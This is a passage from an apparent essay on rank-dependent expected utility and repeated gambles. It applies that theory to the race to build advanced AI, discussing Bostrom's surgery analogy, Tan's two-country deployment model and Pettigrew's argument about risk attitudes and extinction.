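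Ross's condition assumes that a person can lose any amount. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) considers people who cannot lose more than they own, and gets the opposite result for some of them. If the utility of wealth W is −1/W, a person needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 for a package of two and $1,103 for a package of eleven. Someone with $420 would take one bet but not two, because losing both would leave them with only $220.

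### What a cautious person makes of a hundred bets

Buchak's theory allows the colleague's preferences even if he values every dollar equally. Suppose he has Rhoda's risk function, r(p) = p². If a gamble has probability p of paying at least a given amount, p² is the probability that two independent tries at it both pay at least that amount. The gamble's REU is therefore the expected value of the worse of the two results. One bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, and two bets are worth −200 + 0.75² × 300 + 0.25² × 300 = −12.5.

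| Bets | Expected value | REU | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $47,324 | $47.32 |

(The preprint of Thoma's article gives the REU of a hundred bets as $4,004.56, but the formula gives about $4,155.) The gap between expected value and REU is the amount by which risk lowers the bets' value to the bettor. It is $75 for one bet and only $845 for a hundred, because it grows with the spread of the total, which increases with the square root of the number of bets.

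Samuelson's proof fails for such a person at the averaging step. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson traces that step to Event-Wise Dominance, the strong form of dominance that Tversky and Bar-Hillel also relied on. Under this principle, you should prefer one option overall if you can divide the possibilities into events so that you prefer it given each event. Stefánsson sees no reason to divide the possibilities only by the results of the first 99 bets and ignore the last toss, which the colleague might win. Event-Wise Dominance also comes close to implying the independence axiom, so anyone who accepts the usual Allais preferences has already rejected it.

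### Thoma's argument

Suppose the hundred bets come on a hundred consecutive days. A resolute colleague compares whole plans on the first day, finds that accepting every bet is worth $4,155 to him, and accepts them all. A sophisticated colleague reasons backward from the last day. He knows he will refuse the last bet, because on its own it is worth −$25 to him. That makes the 99th bet in effect his last, so he will refuse it too, and so on back to the first day. He therefore refuses every bet and gains nothing, although at the outset he would have paid almost $4,155 to be forced to accept them all.

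Thoma takes this as a reason for defenders of REU to prefer resolute choice, as many of them already do. Resolute choice also lets Buchak keep Rhoda from paying to avoid free information. Even a sophisticated chooser may accept the bets if there is no known last day, because backward reasoning has to start from one.

But a resolute person has to decide which series of choices to plan for. Decision theorists commonly hold that it is rational to consider a small part of one's situation only if considering all of it would lead to the same choice. Someone who maximizes expected utility can judge unrelated gambles separately if their utilities add up, but Rhoda can't. If she plans for seven of the rescue team's choices, she prefers to save four people for certain every time, since seven risky rescues have an REU of 27.7 and seven safe ones have an REU of 28. If she plans for eight, she prefers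 to gamble every time, by 32.1 to 32. Thoma concludes that a resolute person should plan for all the risky choices they expect to face in life, and that on small matters someone who follows REU will then choose almost exactly as if maximizing expected utility. If utility is proportional to the good at stake, that means maximizing expected value.

Thoma says the extension to a lifetime of different gambles is speculation, but there is a good reason to believe it. A small independent gamble hardly changes the spread of a total that is already uncertain. Once Rhoda is committed to two risky rescues, a third adds 4.06 to the REU of her plan, which is more than the four lives she could save for certain.

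If this is right, REU can't justify the cautious everyday choices that made it attractive. A defender could reply that people are free to look only a few choices ahead, or need not always be resolute. Thoma answers that almost any behaviour would then be compatible with the same risk function. Rhoda could refuse the colleague's bets when she considers them two at a time but accept them three at a time. The risk function, which was supposed to describe how cautious she is, would no longer predict or guide her choices. This is a serious problem for REU as an account of ordinary caution, though it matters less for a decision that is much larger than the rest.

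### Zhao's moral version

Zhao applies similar reasoning to moral choices, in which each further life saved, or each further dollar given to charity, does as much good as the last. In one example, a contestant playing for charity on a game show has won $50,000. She can stop or try a question she has a 10% chance of getting right. A right answer brings the total to $1 million, and a wrong one loses everything. Trying would win $100,000 on average, but Zhao grants that it seems permissible to take the $50,000.

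Zhao's argument applies to the contestant even though she will never see that question again, because it requires only a long series of independent decisions, which can differ from one another. Each decision must offer one option with a higher expected value and another that is safer. Zhao claims that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer to take the higher expected value throughout such a series. Someone with that preference who still plays safe at every decision ends up with the series they wanted to avoid. So they should be resolute and choose the higher expected value each time.

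Zhao uses Ross's condition to define who counts as extraordinarily risk-averse, but the condition is too weak for this purpose. It limits only how fast utility can fall as losses grow, so it doesn't constrain a rescue team, which can't save fewer than zero people. Suppose each life a team saves adds 10% less utility than the one before. This team satisfies Ross's condition but would prefer the safe rescues to the risky ones over any number of rounds. Zhao also needs a limit on how quickly further gains lose their value, which Ross's theorem doesn't provide. Such a limit would be easy to justify, because few people would defend this team's values.

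The other half of Zhao's argument concerns everyone's choices together. Disease control agencies around the world must often choose between a plan that will certainly save some people and a riskier plan that saves more on average. Each official might choose the safe plan if theirs were the only decision, but all of them would prefer that everyone took the risk. Zhao proposes that people follow the rule that would give the most preferable prospect if everyone followed it, which here is to maximize expected value.

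An official may object that she controls only her own agency. Zhao replies that she would then be making an exception of herself for no reason that the other officials don't also have, and so failing to treat them as equals. Like Peirce's appeal to an unlimited community, this reply works only if she must reason as a member of a group, and she can escape the conclusion by denying that she must. But she may not need the rule. If she cares about the total number of people saved anywhere, other agencies' gambles already make that total uncertain. An official with Rhoda's risk function would take the gamble in the rescue team's case once two other teams were independently taking the same one. The gambles must be independent because agencies that all rely on the same untested vaccine will succeed or fail together.

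### Where caution survives

Hayden Wilkinson agrees that repetition pushes cautious people towards expected value, but argues that enough exceptions remain for theories that allow such caution to be real alternatives to it. Wilkinson first tries to prove the convergence. The result for REU covers every continuous risk function. The result for expected utility, Theorem 1 in the preprint, requires only that absolute risk aversion always rises or always falls as value increases. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, which measures how sharply the utility curve bends at a given point.

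That requirement is not enough, and the theorem also needs a condition like Ross's. For example, the utility function u(v) = −e^(−v) − e^(−2v) has absolute risk aversion that falls steadily from 2 towards 1. An even bet of gaining 1.1 or losing 1 is favourable, but n such bets have an expected utility of about −1.53ⁿ − 3.75ⁿ, compared with −2 for not betting, so a person with this utility function refuses the series however long it is.

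Wilkinson's simplest exception is a choice between options with equal expected values, such as curing one person for certain or taking an even chance of curing two. A risk-averse person prefers the certain cures however many times the choice is repeated. This disagreement with expected value theory is rather weak, since the theory ranks the two options equally and so permits the safe choice too.

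Another exception is strong risk aversion. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number cured needs more than 2,540 repetitions before they prefer the gamble. Under the REU formula, Rhoda would need roughly 320,000. The preprint gives a figure of only 11 for her, but the formula values eleven gambles at about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 cures for certain.

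The corrected figure helps Wilkinson, but the example is unusual. The gamble's expected value is only 1% higher than the certain cure's, so a person who refuses it gives up very little. If the gamble cured 200 people instead of 101, about 110 repetitions would be enough for Rhoda.

Wilkinson also argues that the attitudes needed to stay cautious throughout a long life are not extreme, because they produce only mild caution in each decision. The rescue team's choice suggests otherwise. If Rhoda's risk function is a power of p, it must be roughly p³⁰ for her to prefer the safe plan over a hundred rounds. With that function, in a choice she faced only once, she would save one person for certain rather than take an even chance of saving a billion.

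The end of life is a further exception if people are sophisticated rather than resolute. Even without resolute choice, people need not be cautious in every decision. Samuelson's colleague could refuse every bet because refusing carried no risk, but in most of life even the cautious option is uncertain. Wilkinson argues that with enough uncertainty still to come, a sophisticated person will often maximize expected value in early decisions. Nothing follows their last decision, so they judge it alone. An elderly philanthropist writing a will might therefore leave the money to a charity with modest but reliable results, though the same person at thirty would have backed a riskier one.

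Zhao accepts a similar exception for someone who adopts a plan late in life, with only a few decisions left. So an old person and a young person can have different duties in the same medical emergency. Zhao compares this to promises, which also make a person's duties depend on their past. The comparison works for someone who is keeping to an earlier plan, but it is less convincing when two people differ only in how many decisions they have left.

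Wilkinson's most important exception is for high stakes. Suppose Rhoda expects to accept ten thousand ordinary risky rescues and also faces one a hundred times as large, in which she can either save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 1,000. Her whole plan has an REU of about 50,118 if she takes the certain option in the large rescue and about 50,096 if she gambles. She therefore takes the certain option, although the gamble would save a hundred more people on average and the large rescue involves only about 1% of all the lives at stake. The large gamble alone has a standard deviation of 500 lives, the same as the ten thousand ordinary rescues combined. Even a resolute person who counts every other choice in their life can therefore be cautious about a decision much smaller than all the others combined.

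Thoma's claim was mainly about small stakes, and Thoma holds that a theory that agrees with expected utility when stakes are small offers no real alternative to it. Wilkinson disagrees, arguing that a moral theory most needs to be right when the stakes are highest. Wilkinson's examples are Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to work on new breeds of wheat. Nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantianism because the two agree about most everyday choices.

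Zhao argues that nearly everyone should maximize expected value in nearly all their moral decisions, but concedes that the argument fails when one decision has much higher stakes than all the others combined. Zhao's example is an ordinary person choosing between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million. The person's other decisions will make little difference to the total, so if they prefer the safe option here, they may well prefer a lifetime of safe options too.

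## The race to build advanced AI as a gamble taken once

Building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything may have higher stakes than all of humanity's other decisions combined. Zhao and Wilkinson both accept that in such a case repetition no longer pushes a cautious person towards maximising expected value. The case is also hard for the long-run argument because everyone shares one result, so good luck in one place can't make up for bad luck in another. And human extinction, the outcome that worries many researchers most, is a terminal loss, after which nobody can take further gambles.

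At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". According to Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies would all like to stop racing but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

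If eight billion people each take a separate 1% risk of dying, the law of large numbers makes it almost certain that the number of deaths will be within 0.1% of 80 million. If they all share a single 1% risk instead, the expected number of deaths is the same, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. Each person's chance of survival is the same in both cases, so by Tomasik's argument from individual chances the two are equally bad. Anyone who also wants humanity to continue will think the shared risk is worse.

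Repetition then adds to the danger. When the rescue team fails in one round, it can make up for it later. A civilization that takes a 1% risk of extinction a hundred times has a 63% chance of dying out (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), whatever it gained in the earlier rounds.

This matters for proposals to limit the risk month by month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap on the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a development period of up to 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and the year or so that a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A company that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would run a total risk of 26%, and three such companies with independent risks would run 60% between them. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project assigns a 75%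 risk to 18 months at full speed. Gan calculates that a lab could reduce this to 8% by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following the original development path after the delay. The 8% figure depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Slowing down without doing the research would only add months of exposure to existing models.

Accumulating risk can also count in favour of a gamble. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year from dangers such as war and engineered diseases, and a successful AI would permanently end that risk. Accepting a one-off 10% risk of extinction to build it would then improve humanity's chance of surviving any period longer than about 105 years. So it matters a great deal whether building AI would start a series of gambles or end one.

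### Staking everything

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared opponents of AI with the campaigners against nuclear power, who were sure they were preventing a disaster but helped keep the world burning fossil fuels. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that most technologies are good bets, and that humanity has done well by taking them, though some went wrong. But a gambler who follows the Kelly rule never stakes everything on one bet, however favourable, and Alexander thought that developing a technology that could destroy the world amounts to staking everything.

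Several readers objected that the Kelly rule does not apply here because the case for it depends on a long series of bets or on logarithmic utility. Someone who takes a single gamble and values every unit of the good equally should stake everything if the bet is favourable enough.

Logarithmic utility would not help much anyway. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a civilization with this utility function should refuse any gamble that adds even a slight chance of extinction to an otherwise safe future. If doing nothing also carries a slight chance of extinction, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the civilization cannot rank them.

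A weaker version of Alexander's point still holds. Humanity can build AI later if it waits, but it can't recover from extinction. Some readers answered that refusing a technology is also an all-or-nothing bet, which is true of a permanent ban but not of a delay. Others noted that AI research consists of many separate projects, so people can proceed in steps and slow down when something goes wrong. That works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from.

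### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares people deciding whether to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because a person who declines to play is safe, while people who decline to build superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 do every day.

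Bostrom's simplest calculation counts only the remaining years of people now alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x can be as high as 97%.

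The figure of 40 is slightly low, because people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 45 would hardly change the limit. The figure of 1,400 is much less certain, because it assumes that AI would soon stop everyone's ageing and that no large danger to humanity would remain. A further 0.1% chance of a global catastrophe each year would cut that figure to fewer than 600, though the limit would still be about 93%. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years of life, which lowers the limit to 33%.

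Buchak's rule changes the acceptable risk less than one might expect. With r(p) = p², Rhoda accepts the gamble if (1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40, which allows a risk of up to 83%. The acceptable risk changes much more if humanity's future without superintelligence is already worth 1 and success would raise it only to 1.1.

| Value without AI | Value if AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, expected value | Highest acceptable risk, r(p) = p² |
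|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% | 83% |
| 40 years | 60 years | 33% | 18% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 9% | 5% |

The two rules never differ by more than about 15 percentage points here, while changing the outcomes moves the limit by almost 90. The last row is closer to the view of someone who counts future generations and expects them to do well for a very long time even without superintelligence. The baseline and the choice of whose lives to count therefore matter more than the attitude to risk.

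The 97% limit also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety improves with time, waiting can be better even for people now alive. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. Bostrom's formula then gives the highest life expectancy, 774 years, if people wait about nine years and launch when the risk is 32%. Launching at once gives 700 years. Bostrom tentatively advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, while researchers have the actual system to study.

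### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out much of what people care about, including future generations. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. He also thinks nobody should take this step without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

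The comparison with surgery is weak on this point, since a patient normally agrees to the operation and risks only their own life. Surgeons can also tell a patient how earlier operations went, but nobody can observe how often superintelligence causes extinction, so the x in Bostrom's formula has to come from judgement.

Another critic pointed out online that the formula gives the same answer if superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that deal monstrous, yet it seems better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple calculation concerns only life expectancy and does not show that such a risk is acceptable.

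People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, in which utility rises with the number of years to the power of 0.74. In the simple calculation, this lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%.

The curvature of the utility function matters more when the potential gain is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who can use AI to speed up growth, but only by accepting a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

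A one-off version of the choice shows why. Suppose a person's consumption c is 1 today, a year of life at that level has a utility of 6, and success multiplies consumption by ten. If utility rises in a straight line (5 + c), a year becomes worth 15 and the highest acceptable risk is 60%. If it rises with the logarithm (6 + ln c), the limit is 28%. On the more sharply bending curve 7 − 1/c, the limit is 13%, and because utility can never reach 7, no amount of wealth would justify a risk above about 14%. Longer lives avoid this ceiling because each extra year adds its own utility to the total. If success also doubled the length of life, the limit on that last curve would rise to 57%. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

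### Why rivals would deploy at a loss

These calculations treat humanity as a single chooser, but companies and governments decide separately. David Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V with probability π. Otherwise its system turns out to have aims that its makers did not intend, and both countries suffer a loss D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

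Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. If the chance of success is 80%, the prize 100, the cost 10 and the loss from disaster 1,000, leading is worth −130 and following −200. Each country would therefore rather deploy first, although both would get zero if neither deployed. With these numbers, a country that fears its rival will deploy at a loss for any prize between 12.5 and 262.5, a range Tan calls the suicide region.

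Greater caution would not stop the race. If both countries used Rhoda's risk function, leading would be worth −306 and following −360, and the disaster would again cancel out of the comparison. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the fear of destruction gives it a reason to wait.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one country holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would deploy only with probability q, holding back is worth −200q, and leading is better only if q is above 65%. So declining removes some of the risk unless a rival is certain to take the same gamble. This makes it important that each side can check what the other is doing.

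The incentive to race is stronger if each country thinks it is the more careful one. If the leader puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, following is worth −300 instead of −200. A larger disaster then makes leading more attractive, because the country believes it is protecting everyone from its rival. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and might speed it up.

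Tan proposes either sharing the prize or making the leader liable for a disaster. If both countries get half of the prize, neither gains by going first. Liability is harder to arrange. Tan's formula implies that a winner-takes-all race needs no liability, but the payoffs imply that the leader's private liability must be as large as D. A penalty due after extinction would also deter nobody, because the company would no longer exist to pay it, so a regulator would have to charge for the risk in advance. In the example, a non-refundable fee of 200 would be enough to discourage deployment unless it was worth the risk.

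### When extinction is not the worst outcome

All of these calculations treat extinction as the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, includes a future worse than extinction. A philanthropist can pay to make extinction slightly less likely, pay to make it slightly more likely, or do neither. In the best future, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. The worst future lasts just as long and is as bad as the best is good. Extinction within a century and a mediocre future fall between these in value, and the mediocre future is by far the most likely.

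Pettigrew gives the best future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the worst 1 in 10 million. Preventing extinction makes both slightly more likely, and since the best is a hundred times as probable, a person who maximizes expected utility should prevent extinction. But suppose the philanthropist has the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, which is milder than Rhoda's. The weight of the best future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the worst rises to about 1 in 7 million. The worst future then counts for nearly five times as much as the best, so the philanthropist should help to hasten extinction.

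With that risk function, the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements made the best future three times as good as Pettigrew assumes, or if the worst were ten times less likely, preventing extinction would again be the better choice. Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction, and leaves open whether the argument shows that something is wrong with the values behind it. But a cautious person deciding about AI would need to know whether building it makes a long miserable future more likely, as well as how it affects the risk of extinction.

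Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. A climber leading a roped party of eight should turn back from a dangerous slope if three members want to, because the preferences of cautious people deserve extra weight.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for other people's caution does not support Pettigrew's method. Imagine two people with Rhoda's risk function, each with a welfare of 5. Someone can toss a coin that will leave one of them at 11 and the other at 0. Each values the toss at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75, so both would rather keep what they have. But their total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so anyone who applies a risk function to total welfare, as Pettigrew does, will toss the coin against the wishes of both.

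Respecting these two people would mean starting from what each option is worth to each of them. A person who cares only about the total can't do that, because it sometimes means choosing an option whose total is certain to be smaller. The method also fails when a choice affects who will exist, as a choice about extinction does. Mogensen holds that someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so we can't say what a gamble on a person's own existence is worth to them. If we instead look only at people's prospects within each possible population, adding a person with a life worth living can lower the value of a gamble, from 6.67 to 4.55 in a case Mogensen gives.

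This reply does not affect Pettigrew's other argument, in which the philanthropist follows their own attitude to risk. A defender of REU who wants to resist that argument must dispute the values and probabilities, or explain why a person's own caution should not govern a choice about everyone's future.
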